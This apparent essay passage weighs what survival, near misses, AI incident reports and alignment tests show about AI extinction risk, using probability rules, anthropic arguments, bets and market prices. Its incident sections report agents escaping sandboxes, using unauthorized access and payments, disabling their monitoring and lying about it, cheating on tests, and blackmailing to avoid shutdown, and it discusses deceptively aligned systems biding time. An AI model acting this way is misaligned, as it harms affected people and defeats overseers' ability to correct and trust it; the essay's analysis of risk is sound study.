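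However, the result covers only dangers that have stayed the same or declined. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that at those odds, even if only one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes.

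Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, doubts that humanity's long survival is very reassuring even about natural dangers. An asteroid or a pandemic would now strike a global civilization, and we can't learn from the Stone Age how well that civilization would cope. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, adds that our species' record is short by biological standards. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years without general intelligence. General intelligence may be the only survival strategy that creates new threats to the species using it, and Klotz thinks even a well-aligned AI that had it would share this weakness.

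### Four years since ChatGPT

The record for AI is far shorter. Edesess (2026), in *Profound confusion vexes AI 'doomers'*, notes that discussion of AI exploded after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so that launch is a natural starting point. Four years have passed since then without extinction. The rule of three therefore gives an upper limit of 3/4 a year on the hazard rate, which is a yearly chance of extinction of 1 − e^(−0.75), or about 53%. At that rate, people would still have a 1 in 20 chance of surviving four years.

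The other methods give different answers.

| Method | Chance of extinction in the next year |
|---|---|
| Rule of three | up to 53% |
| Sevilla and Erdil's formula | 1 in 5 |
| Laplace's rule, counting years | 1 in 6 |
| The formula Baum uses, 1/(3n) | 1 in 12 |
| Laplace's rule, adjusted to start at 1% | 1 in 104 |

Since the record is the same in every row, the differences come entirely from the assumptions. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* explains why the ordinary rule tends to exaggerate the risk of something unprecedented. With no trials, the rule gives a chance of 1 in 2, so in 1950, the first year after two countries had nuclear weapons, it would have put the chance of nuclear war within the year at 50%. Its estimate of 1 in 6 for AI comes mostly from that same starting point, lowered by four years without a catastrophe.

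The essay suggests using 1/(n + M + 2) instead, with M chosen so that the estimate for the first year is sensible. Someone who thought in 2022 that AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone in the following year would set M at 98. After four years without catastrophe, their estimate would be 1/104, or 0.96%. Someone who started at 10% would now be at 7%, so the four years have hardly brought the two estimates closer together.

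The record alone will take a long time to become reassuring. Under the rule of three, the upper limit falls to 1% a year after 300 years without catastrophe, and to 0.1% after 3,000.

Counting conversations with AI instead of years doesn't tighten the limit on annual risk. Suppose people have had a trillion conversations, at an average of 250 billion a year. The rule of three then limits the risk to three in a trillion per conversation, which is again 0.75 a year. If people have a trillion conversations next year alone, the limit for that year rises to 3, which allows a 95% chance of extinction. Conversations also aren't independent trials, because copies of the same model share the same flaws.

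### If the danger starts late

All of these methods assume a constant hazard, but AI is changing quickly. METR's estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months makes it hard to believe that the hazard in 2027 will be the same as in 2023. If it changes, the chance of surviving until time t becomes

P(surviving until t) = e^(−H(t)), where H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ μ(s) ds

H(t) is the total hazard people have faced so far. As Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out, a record without catastrophe lets us bound the average hazard over the period it covers. The formula doesn't include any hazard after that period.

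Suppose the yearly chance of extinction is practically zero until AI crosses a capability threshold in 2028, and after that is 50% if alignment is hard and 0.1% if it is easy. Survival from 2022 to 2026 was then practically certain in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Surviving forty years before the threshold would be just as uninformative. But each year survived after it would favour easy alignment by about 2 to 1, and four such years by about 16 to 1.

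In reality, nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose someone is sure that the yearly chance of extinction is 50% once AI has crossed it, and thinks there is an even chance that AI crossed it a year ago. Having survived that year, they should lower the probability that AI has already crossed it from 50% to 33%. Surviving is evidence about when the danger starts, but it gives them no reason to expect the danger to be milder once it does.

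Barnett and colleagues would reject this model, since they expect AI to become dangerous gradually, if at all. The record is still informative about the future if the hazard rises gradually, but less so than if the hazard is constant. If the hazard has doubled every year, most of the total so far comes from the latest year. The rule of three then allows a hazard of up to 1.6 for that year and 3.2 for the next, which is a chance of extinction of up to 96% next year. With a constant hazard, the limit was 53%. Gradual growth is more reassuring mainly because smaller accidents might come first, but a record that counts only extinction leaves them out.

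Engineers have mistakenly trusted safety records from easier conditions. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger broke apart in January 1986. *Big bang, low bar* recalls that cold weather had affected the O-ring seals and that engineers had warned about them. None of the earlier launches had been as cold, so the engineers' knowledge of the seals was a better guide to how they would behave that morning than the record of successful launches.

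The philosopher Bertrand Russell had a simpler example, a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and then wrings its neck. If the chicken used Laplace's rule, after a hundred safe days it would put the chance of being killed the next day at 1 in 102. Its estimate would fall with each safe day and be lowest on the day it died.

The chicken's mistake is worse than NASA's because the man feeds it in order to eat it, so the good mornings are part of his plan. A misaligned AI system could likewise behave well because it is still too weak to get away with misbehaving. If it understood that developers would retrain or switch off a system that misbehaved, it would have a reason to cooperate until they could no longer do so.

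If a system hiding bad aims never made a mistake, it would look exactly like an aligned one for as long as it was weak, and its good behaviour would leave the odds unchanged. If it had a 20% chance of giving itself away during some period, good behaviour throughout that period would favour alignment by 1.25 to 1. Good behaviour is never evidence for a hidden plan, so someone who thought such a plan was unlikely before seeing it should still think so. The comparison only covers systems that can plan and conceal. A system that couldn't hide its bad aims would probably have shown them already, so good behaviour is evidence against that kind of misalignment.

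### Doom that failed to arrive

Some people look to older fears about technology for a longer record. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor describes a century of predictions that technology was about to destroy civilization, which began in earnest after the First World War. The former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin warned that air power would wipe out European civilization in the next war. Civilization survived the Second World War, which killed around 7% of Europe's population, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War killed in the 17th century.

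After 1945 people feared worldwide radioactive fallout, and then a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) led many to expect mass starvation in the 1970s. Others expected that industry would run out of raw materials or poison the planet, and later that global warming would make it uninhabitable.

Landau-Taylor thinks these scares share a pattern. Careful thinkers show that some disaster is possible in principle. Then they or their popularizers jump to the claim that it will happen soon, without filling in the steps between. An audience that already expects technology to destroy us believes them. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest. He sees the same jump in predictions about AI.

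If we count Baldwin's air war and the six later fears as seven independent trials, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 9 chance that the eighth fear, about AI, will come true. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but the exact 95% upper limit is about 35%. So even someone who fully accepts the comparison can't use the count to show that the danger from AI is negligible. *Memetic Judo #1* similarly calls the argument from failed prophecies technically valid but weak.

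*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* gives a more radical reply, based on the anthropic shadow. It argues that nobody would be around to notice if a doomsday preacher had been right, so "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job." A commenter called Toby objects that once we know which catastrophes happened, our own existence is no further evidence about their rate. The shadow cancelled out for supervolcanoes for the same reason.

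The anthropic reply also doesn't apply to most of the failed predictions. Mass starvation in the 1970s or an air war that ruined Europe would still have left billions of people alive to report it.

There are better objections, and none of them needs a premise about observers.

Some predictions of doom were never tested. Nuclear winter was supposed to follow a large nuclear war, and there hasn't been one, so the absence of a nuclear winter isn't evidence against the prediction. Landau-Taylor does have some physical evidence against it, which is that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 left the upper atmosphere sooner than the models predicted. But that evidence is about how soot behaves, and it would be just as strong if nobody had ever made a false prediction of doom.

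Other dangers receded partly because people acted. By Landau-Taylor's own account, most wealthy countries required industry to clean up its waste in the 1970s, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. These successes are encouraging if people will make a similar effort with AI, but they are no reason to think the effort is unnecessary.

The predictions may also be too different to count as repeated trials. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* mentions the possibility that philosophers and scientists predict the end of the world better than pastors do, and that the arguments about AI are better than the old ones. Ryan Briggs, whose post it was answering, replied that the story of AI risk matches messianic prophecy quite closely, which he called an exceptional coincidence at the very least. But he also considered that the danger may be real, and that people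 may describe it in religious terms because they have no better way to explain something so strange.

The hazard may not be constant here either. Landau-Taylor accepts that technology's destructive power grows over time and that we are surely closer to a catastrophe than people were in 1918. He therefore wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits and not to accept arguments that are missing critical steps.

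The failed predictions do show that a public alarm is weak evidence of danger. Suppose intellectuals raise an alarm about 95% of the technologies that really could end civilization, and about 70% of those that couldn't. Hearing an alarm should then raise a 5% estimate of the danger only to 6.7%. Learning that false alarms are so common is a reason to give up most of the fear that came from the alarm, but not to go below 5%, just as a smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast doesn't make a fire less likely. How far to trust a particular forecaster depends on that person's own record.

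## Using near misses and direct tests of AI systems instead

Humanity's survival to December 2026 is a single observation, and it was almost certain no matter how hard alignment is. Near misses, events that could have led to catastrophe but did not, are far more common than extinctions, and researchers can test AI systems as often as they like.

People will be around to see such a test go well or badly, so nobody can object that only one result was observable. More importantly, the result can be much more probable on one hypothesis than on the other. Suppose a test would go badly 60% of the time if alignment is hard and 20% of the time if it is easy. A bad result then favours "hard" by 3 to 1 and a good one favours "easy" by 2 to 1, whereas our survival so far favours "easy" by about 1.01 to 1.

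### Nuclear near misses

The best-known near misses involve nuclear weapons. In 1961 a bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina. In 1962 American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo, and the officer Vasili Arkhipov reportedly talked the captain out of firing it. In 1980 a missile exploded in its silo in Arkansas, and the blast threw its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system signaled that American missiles were on their way, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. In 1995 Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an attack, and President Yeltsin had to decide whether to strike back.

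Some people conclude from escapes like these that nuclear war has probably destroyed most worlds like ours. Their "nuclear fine-tuning" argument is modelled on fine-tuning arguments about the constants of physics. If each of the last four of these incidents had an even chance of starting a global nuclear war, the chance of escaping all four was 1 in 16. There have also been thousands of lesser accidents, so they put the chance of such a war before 2020 at 95%. If there is only one world, that much luck seems to need an explanation. But if there are many versions of Earth, a few will escape by chance, and because a war kills most people, a large share of everyone alive will live in those few. Our escape is then unsurprising, and it gives us no reason to think the risk was low.

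The even chance is an assumption, and the escapes are evidence against it. If each incident had only a 5% chance of starting a war, we would have had an 81% chance of escaping all four. The record therefore favours 5% over 50% by 13 to 1.

The argument also fails to cancel the evidence, even on its own figures. Suppose a war leaves 5% of the population alive. If the risk of war is 95%, then out of 1,000 worlds, 50 escape with everyone alive, and the other 950 together have as many survivors as 47.5 full worlds. About 51% of people alive today would then live in a world that escaped. If the risk is only 5%, 99.7% of them would. Living in a world that escaped still favours the lower risk by 1.9 to 1 under the self-sampling assumption, with everyone alive today in the reference class, and by 19 to 1 under the self-indication assumption. We would again have to count only the people in worlds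 that escaped to get no evidence at all.

The near misses show that the danger was real. In 1983 and again in 1995, a false alarm reached the people who had to decide how to respond, and better equipment or procedures might have stopped it earlier.

### What twenty harmless incidents show

Suppose there have been 20 incidents of some dangerous kind, none of them fatal to humanity. If each had a 10% chance of being fatal, the chance of surviving all 20 was 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it was 98%. Surviving all 20 is about 8 times as likely at the lower figure, so someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now be 89% confident in the lower one.

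That is evidence that such incidents are rarely fatal, but not that they seldom happen. If the 20 happened over ten years, there were two a year on either hypothesis, and Thomas's result implies that survivors can take that frequency at face value. The yearly risk depends on both how often incidents happen and how likely each is to be fatal. Two incidents a year with a 0.1% chance of being fatal give a yearly risk of 0.2%. If wider use of AI raised the number to 200 a year and each was still as likely to be fatal, the risk would be 18%.

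Twenty incidents are also too few to tell a small risk from a very small one. If each incident had a 1% chance of wiping out humanity, the chance of surviving all twenty would be 82%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it would be 98%, which is only 1.2 times as high.

Investigators can learn more by recording how far each incident got. Suppose a catastrophe has to get past three safeguards, and that out of 1,000 incidents, 100 got past the first, ten got past the second and none got past the third. Each of the first two safeguards failed about one time in ten. If the third fails equally often, about one incident in 1,000 will lead to catastrophe. Investigators can make this estimate before any catastrophe has happened.

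### The AI incidents of 2026

AI companies disclosed many of their own incidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI models taking cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into some of OpenAI's own systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot". The company identified four patterns behind it: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The incident did not affect customers' data or OpenAI's products.

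*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 incidents by mid-October. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Both agents questioned in their written reasoning whether they should be doing this but went ahead anyway.

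A few days later, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) described two agents that had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely told its user it had not. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not consider these incidents among its most severe.

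Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were offline, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic faulted the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

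That search did not cover tests run by others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests at the UK's AI Security Institute. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had authorized in 9 of 43 runs (21%), with effects on real people and organizations. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so the figure does not apply to ordinary use.

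None of these incidents came close to causing extinction. The agents were mostly trying to finish a task or get a good score, the harm was to data, accounts and computers, and people were able to stop them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both deception and overstepping limits. Some came close to what an agent would need to set up a minimal "rogue deployment", a copy of itself running outside its developers' control. But the agents appeared to be far from able to keep such a copy running against a determined effort to shut it down. Even that would have been only an early step towards killing everyone.

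METR also found no agent that had taken effective steps to disable monitoring. This reassurance is out of date, because METR compiled the list before OpenAI published its October cases. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic relies partly on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It lists as one limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

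The chance that any of these incidents would kill everyone was close to zero whether alignment is hard or easy, so our surviving them is almost no evidence about alignment. It is more informative that they happened at all. Suppose someone gives 20% to each of the five levels on Olah's scale of difficulty, and thinks the chance of seeing such incidents by now was 20% if alignment is trivial, 80% if it is like the steam engine, and 90% at each of the three harder levels. Their probability for "trivial" then falls to 5%, while "steam engine" rises to 22% and each of the harder levels rises to 24%. The incidents are strong evidence that alignment isn't trivial, but they hardly help distinguish between the other four levels.

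The published lists are also incomplete. In October, OpenAI added four incidents from June. It had learned of three of them only in August or September, so it may not yet know about some from this autumn. In September, Fortune (2026) reported another case, in which OpenAI agents had taken over a wiki site to share tips on cheating in their tests. OpenAI responded that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

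Unlike the anthropic shadow, this selection effect is a real problem, because an incident is less likely to be listed if the agent hid it well. If developers catch 90% of clumsy misbehaviour and 10% of careful misbehaviour, and the two are equally common, clumsy cases will outnumber careful ones on the list by 9 to 1. Readers could easily conclude that AI systems are bad at hiding misbehaviour.

### Why good behaviour today is weak evidence

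In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger says he is quite positive about how well aligned current models are. He still thinks alignment could be at the hard end of the scale, because developers have so far mostly faced the easy versions of the problems. On this view, we would probably see good behaviour today even if alignment is hard.

In 2024, Hubinger listed among the dangers that training would bring out a misaligned persona, a character that the model plays. He gave this a 10 to 15% chance of being catastrophic. Developers have since found such personas, and they have been easy to recognize, but Hubinger expects this to change. A weak model can passably imitate a villainous AI from fiction, but it is bad at acting as a real superintelligence would. Models get better at this as they improve, and training rewards whichever persona does the work best. A misaligned persona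 that acts like a real superintelligence could be much better at hiding.

One of Anthropic's incidents may be an early sign of this difficulty. In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real systems because they appeared to think they were in a simulation, as they had written in their reasoning. It later reran the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have relied only on what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed. When it tried to read the model's internal activity, it found weak evidence that some of the model's statements did not match its internal state.

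*Have we already lost?* (April 2026) makes a more hopeful case, noting that improvised, trial-and-error safety methods have kept working at higher levels of capability than some people expected. When it was written, models were still bad at acting covertly, their written reasoning remained fairly honest, and nobody had seen a model coherently pursue its own goals or deliberately sabotage a laboratory's work. Incidents in the following months weaken this case somewhat. OpenAI's agents interfered with monitoring, though apparently to complete a task rather than to pursue a hidden aim.

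A commenter under the essay asked whether current models' good behaviour was any reason for optimism. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had forecast that systematic scheming would begin only in models more capable than today's. If a leading pessimist also expected today's models to behave this well, that behaviour can't be strong evidence against pessimism. It does count against the views of people who expected scheming to start earlier.

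### Training misbehaviour away

Developers can also try to fix a fault and test whether the fix works in situations they did not train for. In 2025 Anthropic found that, in a fictional scenario, AI models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained this behaviour away.

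They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios much like the test. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasons for behaving well, it fell to about 3%, and it fell to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. Next they tried examples in which an AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma. These examples were much less like the test but worked equally well with one twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on them also did better on a broader check for misaligned behaviour.

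Anthropic had trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios like the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. As Kutasov and colleagues point out, training a model on scenarios close to a test can make the test less useful for detecting misalignment without making the model much better aligned.

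A good score on a test that developers have trained for is weak evidence that alignment is easy, because it is almost as likely if alignment is hard. A fix that carries over to unfamiliar situations is better evidence, since models that behave well for the wrong reasons should fail more often there. But the evidence is mixed. Anthropic has since found new kinds of failure in simulations, including agents that altered records or hid a change to computer code. When it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but Anthropic's checks before release had not shown that Mythos 5 had a problem this serious.

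### Letting AI do the research

Alignment could also become easier in practice if AI systems do much of the alignment work. In research reported in August, Anthropic's Claude fixed all ten of the alignment failures it worked on but tried to cheat 2.4% of the time, according to Four Signals' *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026). If that were the rate per task and the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one cheating attempt in 100 tasks would be 91%.

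We can only count a failure as fixed if we can measure it, and being able to measure it also makes cheating easier to catch. Success of this kind was therefore likely even if alignment is hard, because the hard part is finding and fixing failures that nobody knows how to measure. Hubinger supports automating alignment research, but he points out that developers would first have to align the AI researcher, and might have to solve some of the hard problems without its help.

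The table gives illustrative probabilities for these findings, counting "trivial" and "steam engine" as easy and the three levels above them as hard.

| Finding | Probability if hard | Probability if easy | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents knowingly overstep limits, as in the 2026 incidents | 90% | 50% | hard, by 1.8 to 1 |
| Models mostly behave well and show no coherent hidden goals | 75% | 95% | easy, by 1.3 to 1 |
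| Some training carries over to unfamiliar situations | 50% | 80% | easy, by 1.6 to 1 |
| AI agents reduce failures that people can measure | 80% | 95% | easy, by 1.2 to 1 |

If the findings were independent, together they would favour "easy" by about 1.3 to 1 and lower the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 43%. They overlap, so the true shift could be smaller or larger. Someone who thinks the incidents were three times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy would instead raise the probability to 55%.

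A more informative test would have to involve the hard part of the problem, which for Hubinger is training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business for profit. During that training, a model with its own long-term goals might pretend to be aligned so that those goals would not be changed. He suggests deliberately creating this problem in "model organisms", AI models that researchers make misaligned in order to study them. Researchers could then check whether their methods find and remove misalignment they know is there. If the methods had an 80% chance of working if alignment is easy and a 20% chance if it is hard, a single success would favour "easy" by 4 to 1, and a single failure would favour "hard" by the same ratio.

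## Acting on the update: policies, bets and forecasting records

People who have worked out what survival, near misses and tests show about alignment still have to decide what to do. This suggests another way to judge a rule of reasoning, by asking whether, before the danger came, you would have wanted your future self to use it.

### Choosing a rule in advance

Suppose a coin either always lands on 0 or lands on 0 and 1 equally often, and you think these are equally likely. If it ever lands on 1, you die and the game ends. Before each toss you state a probability p that it will land on 1, and a friend of yours then receives

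1,000 × (1 − (p − x)²) cookies

where x is the result, 0 or 1. Your friend gets the cookies whether or not you live, and gets the most on average if you state your honest probability.

The coin lands on 0 seven times. Someone who believes in the anthropic shadow says they could not have seen any other result, so the chance of a 1 on the next toss is still 25%. The ordinary calculation gives 1 in 258. Before the first toss, 1 in 258 is the better answer to commit to, because planning to say 25% would leave your friend about 30 cookies worse off on average in that round alone.

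The argument generalizes to a case where, instead of dying, you go on existing but can never act again. Nothing else in the world changes, so the best plan is the same as before. But no observer disappears in this case, so there is no anthropic shadow to correct for.

The test assumes that you care about what happens after your death. If your friend got cookies only when you survived, your best forecast would be 0% every time, however dangerous the coin was. The test also assumes that you were around to make a plan. Nobody could choose a rule before they were born, so the test doesn't refute the doomsday argument. But it works for AI, because most people were around before the danger.

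### Surviving against long odds

Someone who believes in the anthropic shadow might point to an extreme case. Suppose physicists try hundreds of times to start a particle collider that some people fear will destroy the Earth, and it breaks down every time, for a different reason. The believer would argue that the survivors should conclude that the collider is deadly and that they have been lucky.

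A better explanation is that something keeps stopping the collider. Critics of the anthropic shadow call such a hidden protective cause an "anthropic angel". It could be as ordinary as a cleaning company that keeps damaging the equipment. People who attribute their survival to luck should expect their luck to run out, whereas people who believe in a protective cause should trust it more after each escape.

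Suppose someone survives 30 dangers that each seemed to have an even chance of killing them. The chance of doing so by luck alone was about one in a billion. If they had given a one-in-a-million probability to a protector that never fails, the odds are now about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the protector over luck. But the dangers may have been harmless all along, which explains survival equally well. If harmlessness was 1,000 times more probable than a protector before they survived, it still is. Only separate evidence that the dangers were real can favour the protector over harmlessness.

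The restraints that AI companies already use may have kept people safe so far, but they protect people only while they keep working. If a company dropped its monitoring because nothing had gone wrong, it might be removing the protection that had prevented harm.

### Games that end when you lose

Defenders of the shadow argue, more modestly, that survival may teach you nothing *useful*. In their example, a player fires a six-chamber revolver loaded with one to five bullets at a valuable vase, spinning the drum before each shot. The player earns a reward each time the chamber is empty. A bullet breaks the vase and ends the game, but the player can stop at any time and keep the vase.

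If the game was worth playing at the start, it is still worth playing after every empty chamber, since each one suggests that the gun holds few bullets. A player whose gun holds five bullets should stop, but will see no evidence of this until the vase breaks.

A shorter game shows how beliefs can change without changing the plan. A revolver with one bullet has either two chambers or six, with equal probability. As before, the player spins the drum before each shot. The player gets $10 for not shooting at all, $35 for stopping after one empty chamber, $60 for two empty chambers, and nothing if the bullet fires. The table shows the average winnings from each plan.

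| Plan | If there are two chambers | If there are six | Not knowing which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't shoot | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Shoot once, then stop | $17.50 | $29.17 | $23.33 |
| Shoot twice | $15.00 | $41.67 | $28.33 |

A player who doesn't know the number of chambers should plan to shoot twice. If the first chamber is empty, the probability that there are six chambers rises from 50% to 62.5%. The second shot is then worth $42.50 on average, compared with $35 for stopping, so the player shoots again. A player who didn't update on the first shot would value the second at $40 and would also shoot again.

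The update was still correct, and with slightly different prizes it would change what the player does. If stopping after one shot paid $41, the player who learned from the first shot would shoot again and the player who didn't would stop. Shooting twice would still be the better plan in advance, by $1 on average. The best plan already takes into account what the player will learn by surviving.

Someone who thought Russian roulette too dangerous, but was forced to play several rounds, might also reasonably decide after a run of empty chambers that it was worth continuing. Most people are in this position with AI, since a few companies decided to build it.

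Each year without catastrophe can only make those companies more willing to continue, so a company that relies on survival alone as evidence will never find a reason to stop. It needs to decide in advance which test results or near misses would make it stop.

In a version of the vase game with near misses, three chambers are loaded, possibly with blanks, which make a bang but leave the vase whole. Suppose the cartridges are either all blanks or all live, with equal probability, and the player hears four quiet clicks. The odds stay even. Some defenders of the shadow would take the clicks as a bad sign because, given that the vase is whole, four clicks were certain with live bullets and had only a 1 in 16 chance with blanks. But the vase was also 16 times as likely to survive four trigger pulls if the cartridges were blanks, so the two effects cancel, as they did for supervolcanoes. If the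 player heard even one bang and the vase was still whole, the cartridges would have to be blanks.

### Betting on the end of the world

A pessimist who wins a bet on extinction can't collect, so the economist Bryan Caplan's solution is for the optimist to pay first. In a bet with Yudkowsky, Caplan (2017) paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announced a second bet with the same end date, in which Caplan paid $250 for a return of $500. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet that runs to the end of 2027. Colbourn expected human-level AI within five years and put the chance of doom at about 90% if it arrives. His opponent put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million.

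We can infer little from these bets about how probable doom is, because for the pessimist they are loans. Yudkowsky is paying about 5.5% a year above inflation, and the second pessimist about 20%. If a bank offers a lower rate, the pessimist should borrow from the bank instead, however likely doom is, because neither loan would be repaid if the world ended.

Caplan says that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their final years, and that he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. But someone who gives doom a 20% chance still has an 80% chance of having to repay. If they set the money aside to repay the loan, they gain nothing from it, and if they spend the money, the lender risks a default.

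### What market prices can hide

Most investments also pay only if people survive. Let d be the chance of extinction within a year, and b the price today of a safe bond that pays $1 in a year if there is no such risk. Let D be the value in a year of a share, in dollars and adjusted for ordinary risk, if humanity survives. Then

bond price = b × (1 − d)

share price = b × (1 − d) × D

If b is 95 cents and D is $100, then with no risk of extinction the bond costs 95 cents and the share costs $95. With a 20% risk, they cost 76 cents and $76. The share costs 100 times as much as the bond in both cases, so we can't infer the risk by comparing the two prices. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) derive the same result in a more general model in *Pricing Transformative AI*.

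The danger should show up in interest rates instead. In this example the yearly rate rises from about 5% to 32%, because people have less reason to save for a year they may not live to see. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that investors expected neither doom nor an AI boom soon, since the 30-year US interest rate after inflation was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. They accepted that investors could be wrong, and noted that high share prices for AI companies can't be used to measure the risk from unaligned AI, because those shares pay off only if things go well.

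Interest rates are hard to interpret too. Andrews and Farboodi show that extinction and limitless wealth affect prices in the same way, because people would have no use for their investments in either case. They found that long-term US government bond yields fell by about 0.12 percentage points on average around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. In a simple version of their model, this fall means that investors either expected slower growth than before or saw a lower combined probability of extinction and limitless wealth. We can't tell from the yields whether investors were less worried about extinction.

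AI shares could even be expensive because people fear AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper written mostly by AI agents, models investors who buy these shares as insurance against AI taking their income. In the model, if a sudden leap in AI has a 1% chance each year and never causes extinction, AI shares cost 26.5 times their dividends. If a fifth of such leaps kill everyone, AI shares still cost 20.5 times their dividends, compared with 12 times for other shares.

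Nuclear war poses the same problem for investors. MoneyWeek's *Pricing Armageddon* repeats a traders' joke that a bet on doom "will never clear" because everyone will be dead. American shares fell only about 1% during the Cuban missile crisis, according to a 2017 column in Lincoln Daily News. The free-market foundation FEE asks what an investor who sold shares for fear of nuclear war would have bought instead.

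In March 2022 the strategist Peter Berezin put the chance of a civilization-ending nuclear war in the coming year at 10%, but advised investors to stay optimistic about shares. The economist Buiter (2022) replied in *Pricing Existential Risk* that being unable to insure against a risk doesn't justify ignoring it.

A small fall in prices could also reflect a terrible risk. If investors thought there was a 1% chance that their shares would become worthless, and no other effect mattered, prices would fall by only 1%. Econlib (2017) argues that if the missile crisis raised the risk of nuclear war by that much, it was still one of the worst events in American history.

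### Scoring forecasts of doom

Forecasters of extinction have a similar problem, because anyone alive to check a forecast that AI will kill everyone by 2030 will find that it was wrong.

Suppose the true risk that everyone dies is 10%. One forecaster says 10% and another says 0%, and each gets a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if everyone dies and 0 otherwise. Across 1,000 such worlds, the first forecaster has the lower average penalty, 0.09 against 0.10. But the second has the lower penalty in all 900 worlds where anyone survives to compare them.

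Survivors can still learn from the result by looking at how strongly it favours one forecaster over the other. Our survival would favour the forecaster who said 0% over the one who said 10% by only 1.1 to 1, but over someone who had said 99% by 100 to 1. So survival can discredit people who confidently predict doom by a certain date, but it barely counts against those who warned of a 10% risk.

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a forum post from mid-2025, proposes that people worried about AI pause and reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 feels basically the same as when the post appeared. The author describes the date as a "stop loss order", a point at which to rethink. He or she suspects that emotional distress drives some of the alarm and keeps making the danger feel imminent, but accepts that the danger may be real.

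Commenters objected that most forecasters didn't expect anything terrible by 2028. Someone who gave catastrophe a 5% chance by then and a 50% chance by 2037 would have almost nothing to retract if 2028 passed without one. One commenter added that an unchanged world in 2028 would suggest that superintelligence was further off, but would be little evidence of how dangerous it would be. Building it to find out, the commenter said, would be "like pulling the trigger to see if the gun is loaded".

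Choosing a date in advance is still a good idea, because it makes the test harder to keep postponing. It would work better if people also wrote down what they expected to see by then. The condition in the post already looks unlikely to hold, because AI can now complete much longer tasks than it could in 2025.

Predictions about intermediate events avoid the main problem, because people will be there to score them whether or not they come true. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet between Caplan and Karnofsky on whether AI will dramatically change the world economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Forecasters can also name a date by which AI will reach some level of ability, or by which a company will catch a model sabotaging the company's research.

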